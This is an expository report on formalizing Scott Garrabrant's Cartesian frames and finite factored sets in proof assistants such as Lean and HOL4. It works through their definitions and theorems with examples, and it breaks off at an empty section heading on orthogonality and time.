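# Machine-checking finite factored sets and Cartesian frames

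## Machine-checked proof and the two frameworks in outline

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are mathematical frameworks that Scott Garrabrant developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Cartesian frames describe the boundary between an agent and its environment. Finite factored sets describe time and causal order without the causal graphs that most work on causality relies on. Both frameworks belong to agent foundations, a small and mostly theoretical part of AI safety research. Both consist of ordinary mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs, so a computer can check them once someone rewrites them in a formal language, though how much work the rewriting takes is an open question.

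### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean, HOL4, Isabelle or Rocq, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The user states a theorem and builds a proof of it, usually by giving short commands, called tactics, that do things like split the proof into cases, simplify an expression or apply a lemma. The software expands these commands into a complete low-level proof. In Lean, a theorem is a type in the programmer's sense, and a proof is code that has that type, so Lean checks the proof by checking the code's type.

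Only one component, the kernel, does this checking. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, class notes from MIT, put the kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++; the 2026 lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a figure of a couple of thousand. On either count it is short enough for a person to audit, and independent checkers, one of them in Rust, can go over the same proof again. Everything outside the kernel counts as untrusted search. A tactic with a bug in it, or a language model that produces nonsense, can waste time but should not get a false theorem accepted. (Lean does have a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets a file compile with a hole in the proof. A standard command lists every assumption behind a theorem and exposes the hole.)

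Most formal proofs build on a library of already checked mathematics rather than starting from the axioms. Lean's library is called Mathlib. Freer and Subramanian counted 266,437 theorems in it in March 2026, and by July the number had reached 283,067, according to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Even so, ambitious projects routinely need mathematics that the library lacks, and adding it can take more work than proving the intended theorem.

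The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal theorem. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a deliberately bad translation of "every prime greater than 2 is odd". The formal version assumes that p is prime and that p equals 4, and concludes that p is odd. No number meets both assumptions, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean accepts it. Real mistakes are harder to spot. Freer and Subramanian point out that Lean's library often assigns a default value where a textbook would leave an expression undefined. For example, the derivative of a function that has no derivative is 0. A theorem about derivatives can then seem to hold unconditionally when in some cases it only describes the default. They advise proving a few easy consequences as a sanity check, and having someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone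 puts much work into the proof.

### Agent foundations and Pearl's graphs

Researchers in agent foundations try to state precisely what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have a choice, and how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant described his strategy as developing a theory of agents embedded in their environment. "Embedded" here means that the agent's thinking is a physical process inside the world, and other parts of the world can model it or change it.

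Causal diagrams of embedded agents can contain loops. A chess player chooses a move by predicting the reply, so the prediction affects the move and the move affects the reply. But the prediction is also a rough picture of the reply, and drawing an arrow from the reply back to the prediction creates a loop. In Daniel Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant attributed many such loops to confusing a variable with a coarse copy of it. The standard theory of causal diagrams had no good way to represent coarse copies, and he wanted a theory in which the coarse copy can come earlier than the detailed original.

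That standard theory is Judea Pearl's. In a causal graph, the nodes are variables supplied by the user, and arrows run from causes to effects without forming a loop. For example, if rain wets the pavement and wet pavement makes people slip, then rain and slipping are correlated, but among days when the pavement is wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't further help predict who slips. Pearl's criterion for reading such facts off the graph is d-separation, which holds when the variables already known block every path between two variables. A known variable blocks a path if it is an intermediate link, like the wet pavement, or a common cause. A common effect blocks the path unless it, or something it causes, is known.

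A theorem justifies the criterion by showing that Z d-separates X from Y if and only if X and Y are independent given Z in every probability distribution that factorizes according to the graph (each variable depending directly only on its immediate causes). A researcher can also start with independences in the data and infer which graphs could have produced them. Sometimes this also determines the direction of the arrows, which is how Pearl's method infers temporal order from statistics.

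Garrabrant has two complaints about the method. One is that its results depend heavily on the list of variables. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) says that the method infers time from statistics together with a prior decision about how to divide the world into variables. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom will reason from a bad list. Garrabrant gave Filan aiming example in which an object has a number, 0 or 1, and a colour, blue or green, and the two are independent. The object is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Somebody who starts with number and colour sees two unrelated variables, but somebody with the same data who starts with number and grue will in general see a correlation and look for a causal link.

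The obvious remedy, admitting every variable that can be defined on the set of possible worlds, runs into the other complaint, because many of those variables determine one another and Pearl's method handles that badly. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of this. Let X be a list of measurements, Y their mean, and Z the mean plus some independent noise. Given Y, X provides no further information about Z. Given X, neither does Y, because X determines Y. But Z does depend on X and Y taken together. In a graph, d-separation follows a rule that excludes this combination: if Y separates X from Z, and X separates Y from Z, then Z must be separate from the pair. So no causal graph has d-separations that match the independences among these three variables. An earlier extension, D-separation (with a capital D), allows for nodes that are functions of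 their parents, but it fails on the same example.

The example shows that the limitation exists, but how much it matters is less clear. Garrabrant directs the complaint at the early chapters of Pearl's book *Causality*, and concedes that the situation changes if one can intervene as well as observe. He also told Filan that determinism might not be his real objection, which has more to do with refusing to treat variables as real things beyond the information they carry. This dispute matters little for machine-checking, because the truth of the theorems about factored sets doesn't depend on one's view of Pearl.

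### The two frameworks

Cartesian frames came first. Garrabrant began posting a sequence on them in October 2020, as MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced. A frame is roughly a table, with a row for each option of the agent, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell. The same set of worlds can have many frames, each dividing agent from environment in a different way. In the opening post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant does not assume that the agent has inputs and outputs or that it persists through time. He derives versions of these from the pattern of the table, which shows what the agent can force to be true and what it can make its choices depend on. Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces and mostly study them in category theory, the general theory of structures and the maps between them. Garrabrant,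 Herrmann and Lopez-Wild's *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a shorter account for philosophers, appeared on arXiv in September 2021 and covers only a fragment of the posts.

Finite factored sets grew out of dissatisfaction with this. A frame assumes that a world results from a pair of choices, either of which could be changed without changing the other. Garrabrant told Filan that he wanted to derive that product structure too. A factored set is a set of possible worlds together with a way of viewing it as a product, much as a chessboard is a product of ranks and files. The coordinates are its factors, and once probabilities are assigned they behave as independent sources of randomness. A variable is any partition of the set, meaning any division of it into nonempty, disjoint parts, whether or not it was listed in advance. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines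 its value. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. Garrabrant presented the theory in a talk and a series of posts in the first half of 2021, and the paper followed on arXiv in September, the same month as the paper on frames. In the slides for a talk, Garrabrant matched his notions with Pearl's approximately as follows.

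| Pearl's causal graphs | Finite factored sets |
|---|---|
| A given collection of variables | All partitions of a given set |
| Directed graph without loops | Finite factored set |
| Path from one node to another | Time |
| No common ancestor | Orthogonality |
| d-separation | Conditional orthogonality |

The main result, which Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem, is that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given the third in every probability distribution that factorizes over the factored set. It is the counterpart of the theorem behind d-separation. In December 2024, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues published a reformulation of the theory called factored space models.

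### The claim and its costs

This report tests the claim that results about finite factored sets and Cartesian frames are among the easiest in agent foundations to verify with a proof assistant, because they are finite and elementary. Garrabrant came close to calling factored sets elementary when he told Filan that they have very few prerequisites and that a reader who knows what a set is can go through the proofs, but he immediately added that this was "not entirely true".

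"Finite" describes the factored sets in the fundamental theorem, but not necessarily Cartesian frames. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild note that nothing in the definition of a frame limits the size of its table. Although each factored set in the theorem is finite, there are infinitely many of them, so no computer can check every case. Freer and Subramanian give a small example of this difference. To prove that encrypting one bit twice with the same one-bit key gives back the original, Lean splits the message and key into true and false and computes the four cases. For messages of arbitrary length n, there is no finite list of cases, so the proof has to work for an unspecified position in the message. "Elementary" fairly describes the tables and the definition of a factored set. It less obviously describes the category theory behind the frames or the proof of the fundamental theorem, which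 uses polynomials.

"Cheap" is vaguer than either, since a formalization can require little in one respect and a lot in another. It helps to divide the requirements into four parts.

**Choosing the definitions.** Whoever formalizes factored sets must choose a definition in the formal language and convince others that it is faithful. Garrabrant's 2021 paper defines a factored set as a set together with a set of its partitions, which is a set of sets of sets. In the version by Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, the set is a product, and its elements are lists with one entry for each factor. That version probably suits Lean better, because such a list is a function from factors to values, and functions of this kind are primitive in Lean. But checking it would verify the 2021 paper's theorem only if someone also proved that the two versions agree. Degenerate cases also require decisions. The empty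 set has exactly one factorization under the 2021 definition, and Garrabrant told Filan that infinitely many might have been nicer.

**Library prerequisites** are the known results that the proofs rely on and that someone must supply if the library lacks them. They can take far more work than everything else. Freer and Subramanian report that a Lean formalization of de Finetti's theorem, a classical result about random sequences whose order does not matter, took over 43,000 lines, and that most of the effort went into measure theory that Mathlib did not yet have.

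Several proofs in Garrabrant's paper consist of only the word "Trivial", including one that covers a list of eleven identities. A proof assistant needs an argument for each, though often a very short one. Writing these arguments now takes less human effort because language models write much of the formal text. According to Freer and Subramanian, the maintainers of a project on sphere packing in eight dimensions merged an AI-generated contribution of more than 50,000 lines in February 2026. The length of a formalization has therefore become a poor guide to the human labour in it.

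Proof assistants and their libraries change quickly, so a proof that compiled last year may not compile today. Many projects therefore stay on one exact version. The main case study in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, which formalizes a paper that builds every elementary function from one operation, stays on Lean 4.28, although Lean had reached 4.32.0 by July 2026. Staying on one version takes no work at first, but anyone who later wants to combine the old proofs with new parts of the library has to repair whatever the intervening changes have broken.

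## Cartesian frames: definitions and main theorems

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options and E is the set of the environment's options. The dot is a function that takes an option a from A and an option e from E and returns a world a·e in W. There are no other conditions, so A or E may be empty. The frame can be written as a matrix with A's options as rows and E's as columns.

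The standard example in Garrabrant's posts and talks is an agent who either carries an umbrella or doesn't. The weather is either rainy or sunny, so W has four worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun).

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

Now suppose that the agent sees the weather before deciding. A frame has no separate component for inputs, so we represent the extra knowledge by adding a row for each new rule that the agent could follow.

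| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

### Controlling and observing

Let S be a set of worlds, such as the rainy worlds {ur, nr}. Four definitions describe how S relates to the agent of a frame:

- S is ensurable if there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a·e is in S. Some row lies entirely inside S.
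- S is preventable if there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a·e is not in S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is observable if for every a₀ and a₁ in A there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a·e = a₀·e if a·e is in S, and a·e = a₁·e if a·e is not in S.

An agent can observe whether S holds if it can follow every rule of the form "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁", where a₀ and a₁ are rows of the frame. Rain is not observable in the two-row frame. If a₀ is "umbrella" and a₁ is "no umbrella", the agent needs a row with ur under rain and ns under sun, and neither row has both. The four-row frame contains that row, as well as the row required for every other choice of a₀ and a₁, so rain is observable there.

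The extra rows also give the agent more control. In the two-row frame, the controllable sets are {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, so the agent decides whether it has an umbrella. In the four-row frame, it also controls {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, so it can instead decide whether having an umbrella matches the weather. It doesn't control the weather in either frame.

If E is nonempty, an agent cannot control what it observes, meaning that no subset S of W is both controllable and observable in (A, E, ·).

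*Proof.* Suppose that S is both, and let e be any element of E. Since S is ensurable, there is an option a₁ with a₁·e in S. Since S is preventable, there is an option a₀ with a₀·e outside S. Apply observability to a₀ and a₁, in that order. This yields an option a that matches a₀ wherever its own result is in S and matches a₁ wherever its own result is outside S. If a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, then a·e = a₁·e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so no such S exists. ∎

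This proof is simple to check in a proof assistant. The user unfolds the definitions, names the elements given by the "there is" clauses, substitutes them into the "for every" clauses, splits into two cases and replaces equals by equals. The proof uses no induction, counting, arithmetic or library theorems. The case split is optional, because the first case alone shows that a·e is outside S, and observability then implies that it is inside, which is a contradiction. The sizes of A, E and W don't matter, except that E must be nonempty.

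The exception is needed because if E is empty and A is not, every claim about "every e in E" is vacuously true, so every set of worlds is both controllable and observable. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves a slightly stronger version, in which the two notions exclude each other in every frame except those equivalent (in a sense defined below) to ⊤, the frame with one row and no columns.

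By the same argument, if S is observable, then each column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether S happens. The converse is false. In the two-row umbrella frame, each column is either all rainy or all sunny, but the agent can't observe rain. A related theorem is that S is both ensurable and observable if and only if the agent has at least one option and S contains every world in the matrix.

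These definitions can differ from ordinary usage. Garrabrant's slides from October 2020 add a third column to the four-row frame. In that column, a meteor strikes before the agent is born, and every row gives the same world m. The agent now controls nothing, because every set it can ensure contains m and no set it can prevent contains m. Yet it "observes" the meteor, because all its options coincide in that column and so it trivially follows any rule. For the same reason, an agent with only one option observes every set of worlds. If instead the frame has one column and the agent's four options are the four worlds, the agent controls every set except the empty set and W, and observes only those two. Machine-checking the theorem about control and observation would not test whether "observable" is a good name.

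### Morphisms and Chu spaces

Most of the theory concerns relations between frames, and these rest on the notion of a morphism. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions g: A → B and h: F → E such that

g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) for every a in A and f in F.

The function g maps C's agent options to D's, and h maps D's environment options to C's. The equation requires that, for every agent option a of C and every environment option f of D, combining a with h(f) in C gives the same world as combining g(a) with f in D.

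Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild illustrate this with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. The worlds are numbers that record how much she likes the outcome. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 in cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway is worth 5 in all three. Then she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. There is a morphism from the two-road frame to the three-road frame in which g sends each road to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself.

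A morphism from C to D means, roughly, that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. For example, D's agent can ensure everything that C's can. If row a of C lies inside S, then g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) is in S for every f, so row g(a) of D lies inside S too. Morphisms don't always preserve observability. An agent whose only option is "umbrella" observes everything, but if it also gets the option "no umbrella", it can no longer observe whether it rains.

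Since frames are Chu spaces, the frames over W and their morphisms form a category, Chu(W). Transposing the matrix of a frame C swaps agent and environment and gives the dual frame C*. A morphism (g, h) from C to D becomes a morphism (h, g) from D* to C*, so a theorem about agents yields a theorem about environments. The category also has sums, products and a tensor, which correspond to the connectives of linear logic, a logic that treats premises as resources.

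All of this can be assumed without proof on paper, but in a proof assistant only if the library already contains Chu spaces. Otherwise somebody has to prove that composition is associative, that transposing twice changes nothing, and so on. These proofs are short, but there are many of them.

### When two frames count as the same

Two rows with identical entries have the same effect on the outcome, and so do two columns with identical entries. A frame is biextensional if it has no duplicate rows or columns. Merging all duplicates in C gives its biextensional collapse Ĉ. Two frames are isomorphic if some morphism between them has both g and h one-to-one and onto. Frames C and D are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if Ĉ and D̂ are isomorphic.

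Describing the worlds more coarsely can create duplicates. In another example from Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, an agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't. Two of the four environments have only fruit, an orange or an apple, and the other two also have chocolate. If the worlds record only how much the agent enjoys its snack (2 for either fruit, 3 for chocolate), the row for asking becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the row for not asking becomes 2, 2, 2, 2. The two fruit-only columns are now identical, as are the two columns with chocolate, so the matrix collapses to two columns.

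An equivalent definition of ≃ is often more convenient in proofs. Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C to D are homotopic if (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. C ≃ D if and only if there are morphisms from C to D and from D to C whose composites, in both orders, are homotopic to the identity. These composites may move an option, but only to a duplicate of itself.

Almost every theorem below holds up to ≃, so formalizing them also requires proving that each notion involved respects ≃. Controllability and observability both do. The proof for observability transfers the two given options from D to C, combines them there, and transfers the result back to D.

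### Sum, product and tensor

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) again, and write A ⊔ B for the disjoint union, which keeps a separate copy of each set. The sum and product are as follows.

- C ⊕ D has agent A ⊔ B and environment E × F. The option a with (e, f) gives a·e, and the option b with (e, f) gives b⋆f.
- C & D has agent A × B and environment E ⊔ F. The pair (a, b) with e gives a·e, and with f gives b⋆f.

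In the sum C ⊕ D, the agent chooses which of the two games to play, and the environment must have a move for each. The product C & D swaps these roles, so it equals (C* ⊕ D*)*, where * denotes transposition.

The four-row umbrella frame is the product of two smaller frames. It always rains in one and is always sunny in the other, and each has the options "umbrella" and "no umbrella". An option in the product is a pair that specifies what to do in rain and what to do in sun, and the four possible pairs are the four rows. Garrabrant proves the general result that S is observable in C if and only if C ≃ C₀ & C₁ for some C₀ whose worlds all lie in S and some C₁ whose worlds all lie outside it. An agent that observes S therefore splits into two agents, one told that S holds and the other told that it doesn't.

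A set is ensurable in the product C & D exactly when it is ensurable in both C and D. For the sum, it is enough to be ensurable in one of them, provided that neither frame is the completely empty one, with no rows and no columns. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* originally made the same claim about controllable sets in a sum. Ramana Kumar, who worked on formalizing the frames in HOL, refuted it in a comment with two frames over the worlds x and y. The first has rows (y, x) and (x, x), and the second has rows (x, y) and (y, y). The first agent can ensure x but not prevent it, and the second can prevent x but not ensure it, so neither controls {x}. In the sum, the agent can choose either (x, x) or (y, y), so it does control {x}. Garrabrant deleted the claim and called the mistake "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs". The error was isolated and nothing else depended on it, but nobody had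 written out the one-line argument, which a proof assistant would have required.

The tensor C ⊗ D represents two agents working as a team. Its agent is A × B, and its environment is the set of all morphisms from C to D*. Each morphism is a pair of functions g: A → F and h: B → E with b⋆g(a) = a·h(b) for all a and b. Each member's environment can thus depend on the other's choice, but both frames must give the same world. That world is the result when the team chooses (a, b) in the environment (g, h).

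In a small example, Ann and Ben can each ring a bell or stay silent, and the worlds differ only in whether the bell rings. In Ann's frame, Ben's choices form the environment, so her row for "ring" is (rings, rings) and her row for "silent" is (rings, quiet). Ben's frame is the same. Of the 16 candidate pairs (g, h), two satisfy the equation, and these are the environments of the tensor. In one, the bell rings unless both stay silent, as expected. In the other, it rings whatever they do. Neither frame rules out someone else ringing the bell, so the tensor allows for a third ringer.

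The tensor is the least elementary of the three operations because its environment is a set of pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. A computer can list that set by brute force for finite frames, but the number of candidate pairs grows exponentially, and two copies of the four-row umbrella frame already give 256. A general proof about tensors must either work with an arbitrary morphism or determine what all the morphisms look like.

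### Subagents

The relation C ◁ D, read "C is a subagent of D", covers both parts of an agent and restricted versions of it. For example, a sales department is part of a company, and a person who has promised to stay at home is a restricted version of the same person before the promise. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* defines the relation through morphisms. Let ⊥ be the frame with one column whose rows are the worlds, so that row w gives w. Then C ◁ D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning that it equals a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.

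A morphism from C to ⊥ amounts to choosing an environment option e, because h picks out e and g must then send each a to a·e. The definition therefore requires that for each e in E there are a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an f in F with h(f) = e. In other words, every situation that C's agent might face arises from some way of placing that agent in D's situation.

An equivalent definition is closer to the idea of a team. Let Z be a frame with agent X and environment Y whose "worlds" are the options of D's agent. A member's choice x and the rest of the team's choice y determine what the team does. Write D°(Z) for the frame with agent X and environment Y × F in which x and (y, f) give the world that D assigns to the team's option and f. Then C ◁ D if and only if C ≃ D°(Z) for some Z. To derive this from the definition by morphisms, let X be A, let Y be the set of all morphisms from C to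 D, and let x and (g, h) give the option g(x). Then x and ((g, h), f) give g(x) ⋆ f = x · h(f), which is an entry of C. Since every e has the form h(f) for some morphism (g, h) and some f, D°(Z) has all of C's columns, possibly with repeats.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild define two forms of subagent, additive and multiplicative, in terms of a single function p with values in W.

- C is an additive subagent of D, written C ◁₊ D, if some p(y, z) yields both frames up to ≃. In D the agent picks y from a set Y, in C it may pick y only from a subset of Y, and in both the environment picks z.
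- C is a multiplicative subagent of D, written C ◁× D, if some p(x, y, z) yields both frames up to ≃. In D the agent picks x and y and the environment picks z, while in C the agent picks only x and the environment picks y and z.

An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, as if it had made a commitment. The driver who has committed to avoiding the country road is an additive subagent of the driver with three roads. The two-row umbrella agent is an additive subagent of the four-row one, which shows that an agent can lose an observable by committing. A multiplicative subagent makes part of a joint choice and treats the rest as part of its environment. Ann is a multiplicative subagent of the two-person team of Ann and Ben. In terms of D°(Z), Z can have only one column in the additive case, and every option of D's agent must occur in Z in the multiplicative case.

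The decomposition theorem says that C₀ ◁ C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ with C₀ ◁× C₂ and C₂ ◁₊ C₁. For example, if a viola player (C₀) is a subagent of an orchestra (C₁) that could play Brahms or Mahler, C₂ could be the orchestra after it has settled on Mahler.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild prove the theorem in a few lines. If C₀ ◁ C₁, then C₀ ≃ C₁°(Z) for some Z. Let C₂ be C₁ without the rows that never occur in Z. Then C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. The deleted rows played no part in C₁°(Z), so C₀ ≃ C₂°(Z). Every row of C₂ occurs in Z, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂. The converse holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents and ◁ is transitive. The proof works for frames of any size. It is short because it relies on several equivalent definitions of each relation, so most of the work in a formalization would be proving those equivalences.

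### Eight definitions of observability

The eleventh post in the sequence gives eight definitions of observability for a question with finitely many possible answers, rather than for a single set. Let W be nonempty, let C = (A, E, ·) have at least one agent option, and let V = {S₁, …, Sₙ} be a finite partition of W. Write v(w) for the part that contains the world w. The following statements are equivalent.

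1. Each Sᵢ is observable in C.
2. For every function q from V to A there is an a in A such that a·e = q(v(a·e))·e for every e in E.
3. C ≃ C₁ & … & Cₙ for some frames Cᵢ whose worlds all lie in Sᵢ.
4. Statement 3 holds when Cᵢ is the frame that keeps only those columns of C that lie entirely in Sᵢ.
5. C ≃ C₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Cₙ for some frames Cᵢ whose agents are powerless outside Sᵢ. That means that if any option gives a world outside Sᵢ in some column, every option gives that same world there.
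6. Statement 5 holds when Cᵢ is the frame from statement 4, multiplied (by &) by a one-row frame that lists the worlds of C outside Sᵢ.
7. C ≃ External(Internal(D)) for some frame D.
8. C ≃ External(Internal(C)).

Under statement 2, the agent can follow any rule that assigns an option to each answer. The products and tensors divide the agent into one part per answer. In the product, part i may assume that the world will be in Sᵢ, while in the tensor it may assume only that its choice makes no difference outside Sᵢ.

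The last two statements use operations that move control of V between the agent and the environment. Internal(C) gives the agent control over which part of V the world falls into, to the extent that C's environment controlled this. It groups columns that lead to the same part of V as each other for every option in A. The agent now picks a group as well as an option from A, and the environment picks a function that selects one column from each group. External does the same with rows and moves control of V from the agent to the environment.

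The umbrella example shows why this tests for observation. If we internalize the weather in the two-row frame, the agent picks both the weather and the umbrella, so the frame has a single column with the four worlds as its rows. If we then externalize the weather, the agent has to choose one rainy world and one sunny world, which it can do in four ways, giving the four-row frame. These two steps have added two rules that the agent didn't have at the start, so rain was not observable. If we start from the four-row frame instead, the same steps lead to the same single column (after merging duplicates) and then back to the four-row frame, so rain was observable.

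The tensor definitions are the hardest to prove equivalent to the others. The proof has to determine every morphism in the environment of a tensor, with separate cases for the part of V that contains the resulting world. It would be much shorter if ⊗ distributed over &, but in general it doesn't. Of the results in the theory described here, this equivalence needs the most work beyond unfolding definitions and splitting into cases.

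### Where finiteness matters

Hardly any of these results assume that anything is finite.

| Result | Restrictions | Means of proof beyond quantifiers, equations and cases |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable and observable sets exclude each other | Environment nonempty | None |
| Observability through a product C₀ & C₁ | None | Axiom of choice |
| The two descriptions of ≃ agree | None | Axiom of choice |
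| Decomposition theorem | None | None, given the definition by D°(Z) |
| The eight definitions of observability agree | Partition finite; W and agent nonempty | Induction on the number of parts; axiom of choice |

The axiom of choice lets one pick an element from each of infinitely many nonempty sets at once. A proof uses it whenever it selects one representative from each class of duplicate rows, or one suitable option for each pair of options. This adds almost no work to a formalization, because Lean and HOL4 both include a choice principle among their basic axioms.

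Even if W is finite, the theory can't be reduced to a finite check. In a comment on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant pointed out that even over four worlds, infinitely many biextensional frames have a morphism to a given two-by-two frame, with arbitrarily many rows and columns. A computer can decide whether S is observable in one given finite matrix, but checking a finite list of matrices would not prove the theorem. If Cartesian frames are easy to verify, it is because their proofs are elementary algebra with functions of two variables. The HOL formalization did have to take into account that the frames over W of all sizes are too numerous to form a set.

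The last row of the table needs the partition to be finite. Suppose the environment picks a day from 0, 1, 2, … and the world records the day and whether the agent has an umbrella. The agent's options are the schedules that call for an umbrella on finitely many days or on all but finitely many. For each n, the agent can observe whether it is day n, since mixing two schedules this way changes one of them on at most one day, which leaves it an allowed schedule. But the agent can't observe the date, because the rule "on even days do what 'always' does, on odd days do what 'never' does" calls for an umbrella on every other day, and that schedule is not an option. So statement 1 is true and statement 2 is false. The proof that the two statements agree for finite partitions merges two parts at a time, which never finishes when there are infinitely many parts.

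## Finite factored sets: history, time and conditional orthogonality

A finite factored set has any finite number of coordinates, and each combination of coordinate values corresponds to exactly one element. A Cartesian frame differs in having an agent and an environment, and several of its cells may contain the same world. A small example of a finite factored set is the set S = {00, 01, 10, 11} of two-bit strings, with the first and second bits as coordinates.

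### Partitions and factorizations

A partition X divides S into nonempty, disjoint parts, each of which collects the elements at which a variable has a given value. Write [s]_X for the part that contains s, and s ~_X t if s and t lie in the same part. The four strings have 15 partitions, including these:

- b₁ = {{00, 01}, {10, 11}}, the first bit
- b₂ = {{00, 10}, {01, 11}}, the second bit
- XOR = {{00, 11}, {01, 10}}, whether the bits differ

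X is finer than Y if s ~_X t always implies s ~_Y t, which means that the value of X determines the value of Y. Garrabrant writes this as X ≥ Y. Most mathematicians write X ≤ Y, but he thinks of a partition as an ability to tell elements apart, which a finer partition does for more of them. In a library that follows the usual convention, every such inequality is reversed. The finest partition, called discrete, puts each element in its own part. The coarsest, called indiscrete, has S as its only part. The common refinement X ∨ Y puts s and t in the same part exactly when both X and Y do, so knowing it amounts to knowing both X and Y. For example, b₁ ∨ b₂ is the discrete partition.

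A factorization of S is a set B of partitions of S, called factors, such that no factor has exactly one part and, for every way of choosing one part from each factor, exactly one element of S lies in all the chosen parts. The pair (S, B) is a factored set.

The set {b₁, b₂} is a factorization of the two-bit strings because choosing a value for each bit leaves exactly one string. For example, "first bit 1" and "second bit 0" leave only 10. The only other factorizations are {b₁, XOR}, {b₂, XOR} and the set whose only factor is the discrete partition. The set {b₁, b₂, XOR} is not a factorization, because no string has first bit 0, second bit 0 and bits that differ.

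### The chimera function

Given a factorization B and a subset C of B, the chimera function χ_C combines two elements s and t into the element χ_C(s, t) that agrees with s on every factor in C and with t on every other factor. There is exactly one such element, because choosing one part from each factor determines a unique element, and here the chosen parts are [s]_b for each b in C and [t]_b for each other b. If B = {b₁, b₂} and C = {b₁}, then χ_C(00, 11) takes its first bit from 00 and its second from 11, which gives 01.

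Most of the later proofs consist of applying a few identities:

- χ_C(s, s) = s
- χ_B(s, t) = s, and χ_∅(s, t) = t
- χ_{B∖C}(s, t) = χ_C(t, s)
- χ_{C∪D}(s, t) = χ_C(s, χ_D(s, t))
- χ_{C∩D}(s, t) = χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t)

All of these identities have the same kind of proof. Two elements that agree on every factor are equal, so we can compare the two sides one factor at a time. For the identity for C ∩ D, there are three cases for a factor b. If b is in both C and D, the left side agrees with s at b, and the right side does too, because the outer function agrees with χ_D(s, t), which agrees with s. If b is in C but not in D, the left side agrees with t, and so does the right side, because χ_D(s, t) now agrees with t. If b is not in C, both sides take the value of t directly.

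### Generation and history

A set of factors C generates a partition X if χ_C(s, t) ~_X s for all s and t in S. That is, changing the values of factors outside C never changes the value of X.

C generates X if and only if any two elements that agree on every factor in C lie in the same part of X. If C generates X and s and t agree on C, then χ_C(s, t) agrees with t on every factor, so it equals t, and therefore t ~_X s. Conversely, if any two elements that agree on C lie in the same part of X, then χ_C(s, t) lies in the same part as s, because it always agrees with s on C.

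In the two-bit example, {b₁} generates b₁ but not XOR, since χ_{b₁}(00, 11) = 01 and the bits differ in 01 but not in 00. Only {b₁, b₂} generates XOR.

Garrabrant defines generation in terms of sets. C generates X if χ_C(x, S) = x for every part x of X, where χ_C(x, S) is the set of all χ_C(s, t) with s in x and t in S. In a comment on the *Finite Factored Sets* posts, Filan asked whether S should be a single element s, then withdrew the question. A proof assistant would remove this ambiguity by requiring separate notation for the function on elements and the function on sets.

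The history of X is the smallest set of factors that generates X, meaning that it lies inside every other generating set. We must prove that such a set exists, because there could be two generating sets with no generating set inside both. The following fact rules this out.

*If C and D both generate X, then C ∩ D generates X.*

*Proof.* For any s and t in S,

χ_{C∩D}(s, t) = χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t) ~_X χ_D(s, t) ~_X s.

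The first step is the identity for intersections. The second holds because C generates X, applied to the elements χ_D(s, t) and t. The third holds because D generates X. ∎

The full set B generates every partition, because χ_B(s, t) = s. Since S is finite, it has finitely many partitions, so B is finite and has finitely many subsets. The history h(X) is the set we get by intersecting all the subsets that generate X, one after another. By the fact just proved, h(X) generates X, and it lies inside every generating set.

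With B = {b₁, b₂}, the indiscrete partition has an empty history, while h(b₁) = {b₁} and h(b₂) = {b₂}. The other 12 partitions, including XOR, have the history {b₁, b₂}. Even the partition for "is the string 00?" has both factors in its history, because a first bit of 0 doesn't settle the answer.

The history of the common refinement of two partitions is the union of their histories, h(X ∨ Y) = h(X) ∪ h(Y). Elements that agree on every factor in h(X) ∪ h(Y) agree on X and on Y, so the union generates X ∨ Y. Any set of factors that generates X ∨ Y also generates the coarser partitions X and Y, so it contains both histories.

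### Orthogonality and time

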